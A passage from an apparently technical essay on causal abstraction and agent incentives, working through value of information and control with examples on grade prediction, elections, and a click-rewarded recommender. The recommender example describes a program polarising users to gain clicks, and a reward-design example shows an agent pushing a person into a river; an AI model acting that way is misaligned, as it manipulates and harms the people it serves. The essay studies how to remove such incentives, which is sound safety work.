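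The coarse model still gives Z a value of information of 0.5, but it has no variable for the code, so there is nothing to compare with VoI(C). A two-digit code makes the comparison possible. Suppose one digit records the quality of the school and the other records whether the applicant used a paper or an online form, with each form equally likely and independent of everything else. The coarse model keeps a code, C′, that contains only the form digit. Forcing the full code to "good, online" translates as forcing C′ to "online", and neither intervention affects any other variable. The abstraction is constructive, and C′ has its own counterpart in the fine model. Yet VoI(C) is 0.5 and VoI(C′) is 0, so the abstraction erases the code's value of information. The coarse graph doesn't admit value of information for C′ because it has no arrow from Z to C′.

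This test of abstraction does not involve the arrow C → D. To get the value of information right, a coarse model must fit both the case where the agent reads the code and the case where it doesn't.

Suppose the program reads the (correctly printed) one-digit code and follows its best policy, D = C. In a background state where the school is good, Z, G, D and U are all 1. If someone changes the code to 0, D and U fall to 0. Forcing the code still translates to no intervention in the coarse model, so that model would have to produce both U = 1 and U = 0 in the same background state. This is impossible, so the abstraction is no longer strong, and therefore not constructive either. Forcing the code to a constant also lowers the average utility from 1 to 0.5, so the failure appears in the probabilities too.

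A modeller can still get a τ-abstraction by disallowing interventions on the code. The coarse model then has the rule D = Z and an arrow Z → D. This correctly summarises cause and effect, but it is risky to read the arrow as meaning that the program observes Z. With the misprints, the program's best average is 0.8, and the coarse model reproduces this figure if the misprints become part of D's noise. But if the modeller then removes the policy and lets an agent choose any function of Z, the best average rises to 1. The value of information of Z is also too high in the coarse model, at 0.5. In the full model, learning Z would add only 0.2, because the program already has a code that is right 80% of the time.

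A policy makes the decision D a function of its parents, but the usual definitions of abstraction cover only interventions that set variables to constants. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends τ-abstraction to soft interventions, which include the policy D = C if C is a parent of D in the full model. In a coarse model without C, D has no parents, so the only policies are constant or random predictions, and D = C has no counterpart.

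Massidda and colleagues also find that one soft intervention on the fine model may match several on the coarse model, which differ only for combinations of inputs that never occur. They add a stricter condition to single one out. This ambiguity does not affect value of information, because two policies that differ only after an impossible observation have the same average utility.

Little published work covers abstraction in models with agents. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) write that existing research on causal abstraction deals with causal models without agents. They extend causal abstraction to causal games, which are causal models with several decision-makers, and represent the rule behind each decision as a separate variable. They ask when a group of agents behaves like a single agent with its own goal.

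### When value of information survives

The code's value disappeared because the coarse model removed or blurred the code. It follows from the definitions that if the coarse model leaves the right variables unchanged, even an exact transformation, the loosest relation in the sequence, keeps the value of information numerically the same.

Let O stand for everything the agent already observes and X for the variable whose value of information we want. Suppose that:

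- the coarse model keeps D, U, O and X exactly as they are, though it may merge, blur or drop anything else;
- in both models, O and X are not downstream of D;
- do(D = d) is an allowed intervention for every decision d, and it translates as do(D = d).

If the coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one, then VoI(X) is the same in both.

To see why, take a policy π that makes the decision π(o) after each observation o. Its average utility is

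E[U under π] = sum over o of E[U × 1[O = o] after do(D = π(o))]

The factor 1[O = o] picks out the background states in which the agent observes o. In any such state, the policy's decision is π(o), and everything then happens as it would if someone had forced that decision. Forcing it doesn't change the observation, because O isn't downstream of D. So each background state contributes the same utility to both sides.

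Every term on the right depends only on the joint probabilities of O and U after a forced decision, and an exact transformation preserves those. Each policy therefore gives the same average U in both models, so the maximum over policies is also the same. Allowing randomized policies doesn't change the maximum, because a random mixture of policies can't give a higher average than the best policy in it. The same argument works when the agent observes X as well as O. Value of information is the difference between the maximum with X and the maximum without it, so it is the same in both models.

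In the grade example, two experiments are enough to work out every policy's average. One forces the prediction 0 for all applicants and the other forces the prediction 1:

| Forced prediction | Share of applicants with code 0 and a correct prediction | Share of applicants with code 1 and a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The policy D = C takes its result for code 0 from the upper row and its result for code 1 from the lower row, so it earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Always predicting 1 takes both results from the lower row and earns 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. We can therefore work out the value of reading the code without letting the program read it.

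The rule that do(D = d) translates as itself excludes the earlier pair of models in which "choose 1" became "choose 1 and have somebody set the utility to 1". A τ-abstraction that keeps D unchanged satisfies the rule if it allows the interventions do(D = d). The condition on O and X excludes the ticket machines, because although the ticket's colour has the same probabilities in both, only in model A could an agent see the ticket before setting the lever.

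The abstraction must also preserve the meanings of the decision and the utility. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024), which studies agents that learn which of several actions has the highest average reward, gives an example with two actions whose average rewards are 0.62 and 0.38. An abstraction that swaps both the action labels and the outcome values is still exact, but it maps the better action to the worse one.

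However, the result doesn't require a map between background states, separate groups of variables, or any intervention except forced decisions. This fits Everitt and colleagues' remark that their results on value of information, unlike those on the other incentives, hold even for influence diagrams that aren't causal.

### Blurring what the agent sees

When the coarse model blurs X instead of keeping it, a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953 limits what can happen. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states the theorem in terms of channels, which are tables that give the probability of each signal in each state of the world. One channel is a garbling of another if someone who sees only the second channel's signal could produce the first's, perhaps using a random device. For example, a scanner that misreads the code one time in five is a garbling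 of the code.

The theorem says that the following two statements are equivalent:

- channel 1 is a garbling of channel 2;
- whatever the utility function and the probabilities of the states, an agent that uses channel 2 as well as possible earns at least as much on average as one that uses channel 1 as well as possible.

The statement about garbling implies the one about earnings, because an agent with the better signal can garble it and then act as it would have acted on the worse one. The converse is much harder to prove. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) explains that the garbling relation is both necessary and sufficient, so if channel 1 is not a garbling of channel 2, an agent can earn more with channel 1 than with channel 2 in some decision problem. When there are finitely many states and signals, one can check for a garbling with a linear program,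 which is standard and takes fairly little computation.

Blurring a variable is always a garbling, whatever else the agent observes, because anyone who sees the exact value can work out the blurred one. So if the decision, the utility and the other observations stay fixed, blurring X can lower its value of information, even to zero, but can never raise it. In the grade example, the code is worth 0.5, the scanner's reading of it is worth 0.3, and the digit for the type of form is worth nothing.

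The theorem gives no such guarantee about the other variables. If a coarse model removes detail from a variable the agent already observes, the value of observing another variable can go up or down.

Suppose the application form has two pages, and the program already sees page one. On a plain form, both pages carry the school's code. On a split form, the office tosses a fair coin, N, then prints N on page one and N xor Z on page two. The pages then reveal the school's quality only together, like the lamp and the second coin. The table shows what the program would gain by also seeing page two.

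| How the program reads page one | Value of page two, plain form | Value of page two, split form |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0 | 0.5 |
| With 20% errors | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Not at all | 0.5 | 0 |

The bottom row also describes a coarse model that drops page one. As long as the decision is open, dropping page one is a constructive abstraction, because nothing else depends on its contents. This leaves page two unchanged, but it creates a value of information of 0.5 for page two of the plain form and removes the same amount for page two of the split form.

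In the university example, a program that predicts an applicant's grade and observes their high school gains nothing from also observing their race, because the school blocks the only path from race to the grade. Everitt and colleagues then remove the school from the program's observations to make it fairer. This removes the incentive for the prediction to respond to race, but the graph now admits positive value of information for race, so the program would use race if it had access to it. If a modeller leaves the school out of a coarse diagram while the program still observes it, they would wrongly conclude that race can have positive value of information for that program.

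### Blurring the state behind the signal

Blackwell's theorem concerns errors that enter after the signal. A coarse model can also lose detail about the state the signal describes, which can make the signal look more valuable than it is. Rauh and colleagues call this effect paradoxical.

One of their examples translates easily into admissions. An applicant is equally likely to be average, strong or weak. Admitting an average applicant gains the university 0, admitting a strong one gains 1, and admitting a weak one loses 1. Turning an applicant away gains 0. A test gives the result "plain" for average applicants and "unusual" for strong and weak ones. This test is useless to the university because admitting either group gains 0 on average. Plain applicants always gain it 0, and unusual ones are equally likely to gain it 1 or lose it 1.

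A coarse model now merges average and strong applicants into a category called "adequate", and records only how the test result and the gain depend on the category:

| Category | Probability | Chance of a plain result | Average gain from admitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Weak | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Every entry is correct, but the coarse model overstates the test's value of information if the modeller treats the test result and the gain as independent within each category. A plain result then seems to favour admission, because it rules out weak applicants and adequate ones bring an average gain of 0.5. One applicant in three gets a plain result, so admitting only those applicants appears to yield an average of 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6. The best average without the test is 0 in the coarse model, so the model puts the test's value of information at 1/6, when its true value is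 0.

Rauh and colleagues show that blurring the state in this way is equivalent to replacing each state with a random one from the same category before generating the signal. Here, that means replacing each applicant with a random applicant from the same category and testing the substitute. This can't increase the mutual information between the signal and the state, but it can still increase the signal's value, which depends on which states the signal helps to distinguish and what the agent can gain by distinguishing them. The real test gives the same result, "unusual", to the applicants the university most wants to tell apart.

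Their main example has the same structure. It compares two signals that have exactly the same relation to the blurred state. The first carries no information about the exact state beyond what the blurred state gives, and can be produced by simulating the second from the blurred state. The second carries more information about the exact state. Yet an agent earns 1/2 with the first signal and only 3/8 with the second, and it can also earn 3/8 with no signal by always taking the same action. The value of information is therefore 1/8 for the first signal and zero for the second.

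This is consistent with the result about exact transformations, because the admissions model with categories isn't exact, even though it keeps the decision, the test and the utility. If the university admits everyone, plain applicants bring a utility of exactly 0 in the detailed model but 0.5 on average in the coarse one, so the joint probabilities of the test result and the utility differ. The kind of applicant affects both the test result and the utility. Merging kinds hides part of this common cause, but the hidden part still connects the two.

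### Dropping a common cause altogether

The same problem is more severe when a modeller drops the common cause completely, which in the grade example means removing the school's quality, Z, while keeping the code and the grade. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller may remove any variable that no allowed intervention sets, as long as the graph has no loops. They add that removing a common parent will generally leave its children with dependent noise terms. Their theorem holds only because their definition of a causal model allows such dependence. But a structural causal influence model requires independent noise terms, and the graphical criteria for incentives rely on this.

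Giving the code and the grade separate noise terms doesn't help by itself. Beckers and Halpern show that one can rewrite any probabilistic causal model so that each variable has its own noise term, but their construction gives probability zero to any background state in which those terms differ, so the terms are perfectly correlated.

A modeller who wants an ordinary influence diagram without Z must thus either leave the code and the grade unconnected or draw an arrow for an effect that doesn't exist. Both diagrams are partly wrong. The last column of the table uses the response incentive, which requires every optimal policy to react to some intervention on the grade.

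| Diagram | Value of information of the code | Value of control of the code, when the program can't see it | Response incentive on the grade, when the program sees the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, with Z | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Z dropped, no arrow between code and grade | 0 | 0 | No |
| Z dropped, code → grade | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Z dropped, grade → code | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

With no arrow, no path leads from the code to the utility, so the graphical criterion rules out any value of information. The criterion is still sound, but it gives the wrong answer here because it assumes independent noise terms, and those of the code and the grade are dependent.

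The arrow from code to grade has the same effect as the false arrow from the coin's display to the utility. The coarse model gives the right value for seeing the code, but it also gives the code a value of control of 0.5, even though the code is just a number on a form and affects no one's grade.

With the arrow from grade to code, both figures for the code are correct, but the diagram is now wrong about the effect of changing a grade. The best policy is to predict whatever grade the code indicates, so in this diagram, changing a student's grade would change the school's code and therefore the prediction. In reality, the office sets the code according to the quality of the school, so changing one grade would not change the prediction.

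Both diagrams with a false arrow reproduce every frequency in the records, and each is an exact transformation of the full model for a limited list of interventions. The code → grade diagram is exact as long as nobody forces the code, and the grade → code diagram as long as nobody forces the grade. Both lists can include every forced prediction, which is all that value of information requires, so both diagrams give the correct 0.5. The value of control of the code depends on what happens when somebody sets the code, so the code → grade diagram can't support a conclusion about it.

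Everitt and colleagues give two similar examples to show that their incentive concepts need fully causal diagrams. In one, the diagram omits a real arrow from a variable X to the utility, so X wrongly appears to have neither value of control nor an instrumental control incentive. In the other, the diagram reverses the arrow between two variables, which hides a possible response incentive and a possible value of control. Both faulty diagrams give the same joint probabilities as the correct ones under every policy, and they would count as acceptable under the weaker definitions of a causal influence diagram that some earlier authors used.

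In the grade example, the modeller can avoid all three errors without knowing anything about schools by adding a hidden node, H, with arrows to the code and the grade, which both copy it. The noise terms are then independent again, the code has a value of information of 0.5 and no value of control while the program can't observe it, and the grade has no response incentive. H also has a value of information and a value of control of 0.5 each, but these figures are hard to act on because the modeller doesn't know what H stands for. Merging the quality and the code into one "school" variable would avoid the hidden node, but the program would then observe only part of the merged variable.

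For fairness, the diagram with no arrow is the most worrying of the three. Everitt and colleagues warn that a program can in effect gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations between that attribute and what it observes. If the modeller leaves out a common cause that produces such a correlation, an entry on a form will look harmless in the diagram, but a program trained for accuracy will learn to use it.

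## Voters and advertisements, where control of a group differs from control of its members

When a coarse model merges several variables into one, an agent may have an incentive to influence the merged variable but none to influence any of its parts, or the other way round. Both can happen in an election.

This election example comes from Beckers and Halpern. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign in favour can air both, either or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has one variable per voter, X1 to X99, which equals 1 for a vote in favour. It also has a variable T for the total. Each voter's noise term determines how that person would vote under each choice of advertisements. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters or young singles, and keeps only the number of votes in favour from each group, G1, G2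 and G3. It also replaces T with T′, which records only whether the proposition won.

At first, Beckers and Halpern allow interventions only on the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote in favour has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the group total could still be anything from 1 to 33. Forcing all 33 votes in a group has a counterpart, as does forcing T. With these interventions added, they write, the example becomes a constructive abstraction. In their version, all members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, but the abstraction doesn't depend on this. The group's noise term only has to specify how many members would vote in favour under each choice of advertisements.

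To turn the election into a decision problem, let D be the campaign's choice among the four options, and let U be 1 if the proposition wins and 0 otherwise. U depends on T only through whether T is at least 50, so the coarse model can keep U unchanged.

### When a group's incentive carries over

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive for a single variable, but comparing G1 with the 33 votes behind it requires a definition for sets. Carey's thesis extends the definition to sets, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) likewise treats a set of variables as one variable whose value is a set of values. Let Z be a group of variables, and let Z(d) list the values its members would have taken, in the same background state, had the decision been d. U(Z(d)) is then the utility when all the members take those values at once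 and the decision is still the one the policy makes.

With this extended definition, the incentive on a coarse variable equals the incentive on its whole group. The result follows from the definitions of abstraction under these conditions:

- the coarse model is a constructive abstraction that leaves D, U and the agent's observations O unchanged;
- O is not downstream of D in either model;
- each coarse background state has the total probability of the fine background states that map to it.

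If Y is the coarse variable computed from Z, then for every policy, every observation o and every alternative decision d,

E[U(Y(d)) | o] in the coarse model = E[U(Z(d)) | o] in the fine model

The proof follows the nested counterfactual through one background state u of the fine model and its counterpart u′ in the coarse model.

1. The agent observes the same o in u and u′, so a policy π makes the same decision, π(o), in both. If the policy randomizes, we use the same random number in both.
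2. Now suppose the decision had been d. Since D is unchanged, do(D = d) translates as itself, and the two models agree about its results. If the members of the group would have taken the values z in u, then Y would have taken the corresponding value y in u′.
3. Return the decision to π(o) and force the group to z. Forcing the whole group fixes Y at y and leaves the other coarse variables free, so this translates as do(D = π(o), Y = y). The models agree about this intervention too, so U is the same in both.
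4. Average over all the background states in which the agent observes o.

The third step assumes that the swap doesn't change what the agent observes. This holds because variables that influence an observation are not downstream of D, and the swap leaves such variables unchanged.

An exact transformation that keeps D, O and U gives each policy the same average utility, so both models also have the same optimal policies. The coarse variable therefore has an incentive exactly when the group has one, and the difference in average utility is the same size in both models. Agreement in probabilities would not be enough for the third step, as the example of the two ticket machines shows.

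The proof uses only interventions that set the decision, alone or together with the whole group, so it holds for any τ-abstraction that allows these, provided that no other coarse variable depends on the members of the group. The original election does not qualify because it allows interventions only on the advertisements. A modeller could replace the arrows from the groups to the winner with arrows from the advertisements, and add a noise term that records who would win under each choice. The new model would correctly predict the result of every choice of advertisements, but no group in it would have a control incentive.

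### Voters who back each other up

An incentive on a group doesn't imply an incentive on any of its members. Suppose there are only three voters and one advertisement. All three vote in favour if the campaign airs it (D = 1) and against if it doesn't (D = 0), and the majority wins:

X1 = X2 = X3 = D and U = 1[X1 + X2 + X3 ≥ 2]

Airing the advertisement is the only optimal choice, and it gives U = 1. If only the first voter votes as they would have without the advertisement, the other two still carry the proposition and U stays at 1. The same is true of each of the other voters, so no single voter has an instrumental control incentive. If all three vote as they would have without the advertisement, U falls to 0, so the group does have one. In a coarse model that keeps only the number of votes in favour, that number also has an instrumental control incentive, as the result above requires.

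In the election with 99 voters, groups can back each other up in the same way. Suppose that the voters who follow the advertisement vote in favour only if it airs, and that everyone else always votes against. The campaign wins by airing it in each of these cases:

| Who follows the advertisement | Votes in favour | Incentive on one follower | Incentive on one group | Incentive on all 99 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
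| Everyone | 99 | No | No | Yes |
| Groups 1 and 2 | 66 | No | Groups 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Group 1 and 17 members of group 2 | 50 | Yes | Groups 1 and 2 | Yes |

In the first row, reversing any one group's votes still leaves 66 in favour. A coarse model with three groups therefore shows no incentive on any of them, but a model with a single variable for the whole electorate shows an incentive on that variable. Both models are right about their own variables, so the three separate results don't imply that the campaign has no reason to influence voters.

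The zeros in the table depend on voters being perfectly predictable. Suppose that each of the three voters independently follows the advertisement with probability 0.9, and otherwise always votes against. Airing the advertisement then wins the vote 97.2% of the time. If one voter votes as they would have without the advertisement, this falls to 81%, so there is now an incentive to control each voter. With 99 such voters, one person's vote changes the result with a probability of only about 1.3 × 10⁻²³. The definition still counts this as an incentive, because it requires only that two averages differ. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results don't help to compare the strength of incentives. Strength matters in a large electorate, because splitting a bloc into more voters can make the incentive to control each voter negligible while the incentive to control the bloc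 stays large.

### Effects that cancel

The reverse can also happen. Suppose an advertisement wins over one voter, puts off another and brings in a donation worth as much as a vote. With D equal to 0 or 1,

X1 = D, X2 = −D and U = X1 + X2 + D

The two votes cancel, so U = D, and the best choice is to air the advertisement, which gives a utility of 1. The second column of the table shows the utility if the campaign airs the advertisement but the variable takes the value it would have had without the advertisement.

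| Variable | Utility after the swap | Instrumental control incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| X2 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| X1 + X2 | 1 | No | 1 |

The campaign would lose 1 if the advertisement stopped winning over the first voter and gain 1 if it stopped putting off the second. The campaign has a control incentive on both voters, because the definition counts a difference in either direction. Everitt and colleagues explain the definition by asking whether the choice would matter if the agent could choose how D influences X independently of D's other effects. The choice would not matter for the sum, because the sum is 0 whatever the campaign does.

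Replacing X1 and X2 with their sum S gives a coarse model with the rules S = 0 and U = S + D. This model is a constructive abstraction in which forcing both votes translates to setting S, but forcing only one has no translation. The coarse model correctly shows no incentive to control the pair, but a reader who takes S to stand for each voter would miss two incentives, one for each voter.

The last column gives the value of control, which is what the campaign would gain if it could set a variable directly. It could earn 2 by setting S to 1, even though its advertisement has no influence on S. The advertisement's effect on X1 matters, but controlling X1 would add nothing because the campaign already has that vote.

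### What the graph can still rule out

In both examples, the fine graph contains the path D → X → U for every member, so it admits the incentive on each of them, including the three voters on whom there is no incentive in the model.

If no member of a group lies on a directed path from D to U, the coarse variable has no control incentive, so a modeller can safely apply the path criterion to the members one at a time. If the coarse variable did have an incentive, its group would have one too, and replacing Z with Z(d) would change the utility in some background state. The replacement changes only members downstream of D, and it can affect the utility only if at least one of the changed members is upstream of U. That member would lie on a directed path from D to U. Calculating each member's incentive numerically is not a safe test, because the coarse variable can have an incentive even when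 no member does, as in the three-voter example.

The coarse graph sometimes rules out more than the fine one. In the example with cancelling votes, S is always 0, so the coarse graph needs no arrow from D to S and doesn't admit the incentive. The fine graph admits it for the pair X1 and X2, because the arrows don't show that the effects cancel. A modeller gets this benefit only by working out the rule for S, because merging the two nodes and keeping their arrows would leave D → S → U in the graph.

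### Value of control and the inputs to a choice

An agent that controls a variable gives it a new function, which can use only the variable's existing inputs in the graph. A coarse model can therefore give the wrong value of control, either because it is wrong about what happens when someone forces the variable to a value or because it changes the inputs available to the new function.

To see when neither problem arises, let X be a variable with inputs P, and let the agent choose a policy π and a new function g for X. The average utility is

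E[U under π and g] = sum over o and p of E[U × 1[O = o, P = p] after do(D = π(o), X = g(p))]

This extends the earlier formula for value of information, and the same argument proves it. The function g may also use X's noise term, but if the noise terms are independent, this only lets g randomize, which can't raise the best average.

Every term depends on the joint probabilities of O, P and U after D and X have both been forced. An exact transformation therefore preserves the value of control of X numerically if:

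- D, O, U, X and P stay exactly as they are, and P contains the inputs of X in both models;
- O is not downstream of D in either model;
- do(D = d) and do(D = d, X = x) are allowed for all values and translate as themselves.

The interventions on X, which value of information didn't need, exclude errors like the false arrow from a school's code to its students' grades.

A constructive abstraction still gives the right answer about control of a merged variable if the agent may only fix constants. This is because each way of fixing the whole group corresponds to a value of the coarse variable, and each coarse value can be produced by fixing the group in at least one way. Suppose three voters ignore the advertisement and always vote against the proposition. Controlling one vote is worth nothing, but controlling all three is worth 1, as is controlling the number of votes in favour. Here too,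 controlling the group has value when controlling a single member does not, even though the campaign's decision has no influence on the votes.

The situation changes when the new function can depend on something. Suppose voters will care about one of two issues on polling day, and a fair coin flip, A, determines which. The campaign's website, X1, can depend on A. Its leaflet, X2, goes to the printer before anyone knows A, and by default it covers issue 0. Only the leaflet affects the result, not the website or the advertisements, so U = 1[X2 = A]. Without any control, the campaign wins half the time.

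| What the agent controls | Where it can use A | Best average | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | In the website | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaflet | Nowhere | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both, using the fine graph | In the website | 0.5 | 0 |
| Merged "publicity" variable | In the website and the leaflet | 1 | 0.5 |

The merged variable, Y, is the pair (X1, X2), so merging loses no detail. The abstraction is constructive, and the two models give the same results for every intervention that sets variables to constants. But Y needs an arrow from A, because the website can respond to A. A new function for Y may then use A to set both parts of the pair, including the leaflet. Pooling the inputs in this way creates a value of control of 0.5.

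No change to the website and leaflet that is consistent with the fine graph has the same effect. If the allowed interventions included new functions as well as constants, this intervention would violate Rubenstein and colleagues' requirement that every coarse intervention have a fine counterpart. A modeller can avoid the error by allowing only functions for Y that combine a website rule that uses A with a leaflet rule that doesn't use A. The merged variable's value of control is then 0, which is the correct value.

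Pooling can't make joint control look less valuable if Y keeps all of the members' outside inputs and the group doesn't influence those inputs. Any set of rules for the members then gives a rule for Y with the same results, and Y may also have rules that no set of member rules can reproduce.

Removing an input can have the opposite effect. Suppose the printer does receive a poll report, C, which copies A, but ignores it and always prints a leaflet on issue 0. Because nothing currently depends on the report, dropping it is a constructive abstraction. In the fine model, an agent that controlled the leaflet could make it follow the report and win every time, so control of the leaflet is worth 0.5. In the coarse model, the leaflet has no inputs and control of it is worth 0. Dropping the report erases value of control, just as dropping the code erased value of information in the grade example.

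### Direct effects depend on which mediators the model includes

A mediator is a variable that carries part of one variable's effect on another. Adding or dropping mediators changes how much of an effect counts as direct. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues discuss this for image classifiers in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025). They explain a classifier's output by asking how it would change if the person in a photograph differed in some respect, such as age or hair colour.

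Bjøru and colleagues compare three lists of named concepts. If "young" is the only concept listed, the whole effect of age on the classifier counts as direct. If the list also includes grey hair and glasses, part of the effect passes through them and counts as indirect. If it includes every physical feature through which age affects the image, the whole effect is indirect. The total effect is the same in all three cases, so they consider it a more consistent measure than the direct effect.

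They also calculated both kinds of effect for classifiers trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. The table gives the probabilities that a change to the person would change the classifier's answer.

| Change | Other concepts respond | Other concepts stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Makeup, for young women without it whom the classifier rated unattractive | 0.410 | 0.353 |
| Old instead of young, for young people it classified as young | 0.972 | 0.966 |
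| Old instead of young, for one woman's photograph | 0.121 | 0 |

In the causal model for the first row, makeup affects whether a person appears to have a pointy nose or arched eyebrows, which explains the difference between the two columns. In the last row, the classifier still classified the woman as young when the researchers aged her without adding grey hair or glasses, but not when they added either. For this photograph, the effect therefore passes entirely through those two concepts, although for the larger group it is almost all direct.

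The figures depend on the causal graph, and Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to choose the directions of its arrows. They also had to generate the altered photographs, and some were of poor quality. The results illustrate the difference between the two kinds of effect better than they measure the effects of makeup or age.

This matters for control incentives because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an instrumental control incentive is a natural indirect effect: the effect that the decision has on utility through a particular variable. Suppose an advertisement raises the campaign's utility by 10, of which 6 comes from press coverage, 3 from conversations between neighbours and 1 from donations. If these effects simply add up, the models divide the 10 as follows:

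| Mediators in the model | Through press coverage | Through conversations | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not shown | Not shown | 10 |
| Press coverage | 6 | Not shown | 4 |
| Press coverage and conversations | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Dropping the conversations from the model doesn't change the incentive on press coverage. This is the earlier result applied to a group with one member, for a τ-abstraction that allows interventions on the advertisement and the coverage but not on the conversations. The model no longer has a node for the conversations, so it has no incentive on them, and their contribution of 3 becomes part of the direct effect.

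Direct and indirect effects do not always sum to the total effect. If the advertisement affects the result only through press coverage, and the coverage affects only votes, the full effect passes through both the coverage and the votes. With the three voters who back each other up, the total effect is 1, but the direct effect and the effect through each voter are all 0.

Dropping a mediator can also leave a hidden common cause. If press coverage influences both the conversations and the result, removing it causes the same problem as removing the school's quality from the grade example. Even if the modeller keeps the coverage, experiments may not determine the effect that passes through conversations alone, for the same reason as in the ticket machine with a visible board. Bjøru and colleagues make a related distinction about an arrow from gender to smiling. If gender affects smiling through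 society's expectations, the arrow can stay when the modeller leaves those expectations out. If the two are correlated only because of how the photographs were selected, a causal arrow would be wrong.

The choice of mediators matters in practice for a method that Farquhar and colleagues propose for removing control incentives. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method trains an agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To do this, the designer calculates the reward as if the delicate variable had taken a value that doesn't depend on the agent's action, such as its value under some default action.

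They demonstrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10. When the designer calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path, the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

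The method works only if the model includes the person's position. A coarse model might treat each complete plan as a single decision and leave out the position. Taking the long path is then worth 1, trying the short path without pushing is worth 0, and pushing first is worth 10. All three figures are correct, but the whole effect is now direct, so the designer has no variable to hold fixed.

The designer must also protect the right group of votes. If the three voters' choices are delicate and the designer holds only the first vote at the value it would have without the advertisement, the campaign still wins by airing it. The first voter will still see the advertisement and change their vote, which is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' warning that an agent may continue to change a protected variable as a side effect. If the designer holds all three votes in this way, airing the advertisement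 earns the campaign nothing.

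## Content recommendation, where opinions before and after are merged

A modeller may merge a variable with its own later value, such as a user's opinions before and after a recommendation. The recommendation can influence only the later opinions, but the merged node includes both, so the coarse graph may admit a control incentive that the designers had removed.

### A reward for predicted clicks

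Everitt and colleagues describe a program that chooses which posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but don't want it to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. It might do this because, for example, an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. In their diagram, the influenced opinions lie on a directed path from the posts to the clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

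Everitt and colleagues' redesign rewards the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, so the graph no longer admits a control incentive on those opinions. The program still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to choose posts the user would like. The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, without the effects of earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the program offered that post alone.

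Let B be the user's opinions before the posts, A the opinions after them, M the model of the original opinions, D the choice of posts and U the reward. To keep the diagram small, suppose that the same model informs the program and predicts the clicks. The following arrows fit the description:

- in both versions, B → M, B → A and D → A, with M → D if the program observes the model;
- with a reward for clicks, A → U and D → U;
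- with a reward for predicted clicks, M → U and D → U.

Suppose 70% of users start out moderate (B = 0) and 30% partisan (B = 1). The program shows a mild post (D = 0) or a polarising one (D = 1), and a polarising post makes anyone partisan. Moderates click only on mild posts, and partisans only on polarising ones. M copies B, but the program does not observe it. The last column shows the average reward if the program makes its best choice but A takes the value it would have had after the other post.

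| Reward | Mild post | Polarising post | Best choice, with A swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, 1[D = A] | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted clicks, 1[D = M] | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The program polarises every user and has a control incentive on A when it is rewarded for clicks. Rewarding it for predicted clicks instead removes that incentive, and the program shows the mild post.

### Merging the opinions

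A modeller might now replace B and A with a single node called "opinions". *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for drawing the new graph. The modeller sorts the variables into separate clusters and draws an arrow from one cluster to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. A two-headed arrow joins two clusters if a hidden noise term affects members of both. If the new graph contains a cycle, the clustering is inadmissible.

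The merge is inadmissible if the program observes M, because the arrows B → M → D → A become

opinions → M → D → opinions

Anand and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A drug affects sleep quality, blood pressure affects a patient's other illnesses, and the patient's medication history affects whether they get the drug. Grouping sleep quality with blood pressure, and the other illnesses with age and medication history, creates a loop from the drug through both clusters and back.

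Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, allow such cycles. The fine graph still has no cycles, so they accept a conclusion only if it holds in every acyclic fine graph that could have produced the given cluster graph. At least one such fine graph exists unless the cluster graph has a cycle containing only single-member clusters. Their rules concern the effects of interventions, but the same idea can be applied to control incentives.

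In the recommender, the only arrow out of the opinions cluster leads to M, and M has an arrow to D. Any path from D through either opinion to the reward would therefore pass through M and create a loop in the fine graph. Since the fine graph has no loops, it can't admit a control incentive on either opinion. The cyclic graph thus gives the right answer, although simply following its arrows along the path D → opinions → M → U would lead to the opposite conclusion. The argument fails if M only informs the program and a second model, N, predicts the clicks. The path D → A → N → U would not create a loop, so the cluster graph would no longer rule out the incentive, even though N depends only on B.

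If the program does not observe M, the merge is admissible, and the cluster graph contains

D → opinions → M → U

The merged graph admits a control incentive on the opinions, which the redesign had removed. It also admits one on M, the model that predicts the clicks, as though the program could increase its reward by tampering with M. The fine graph admits neither incentive, because the posts influence the later opinions, A, while M depends on the earlier ones, B.

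### Keeping both opinions as a pair

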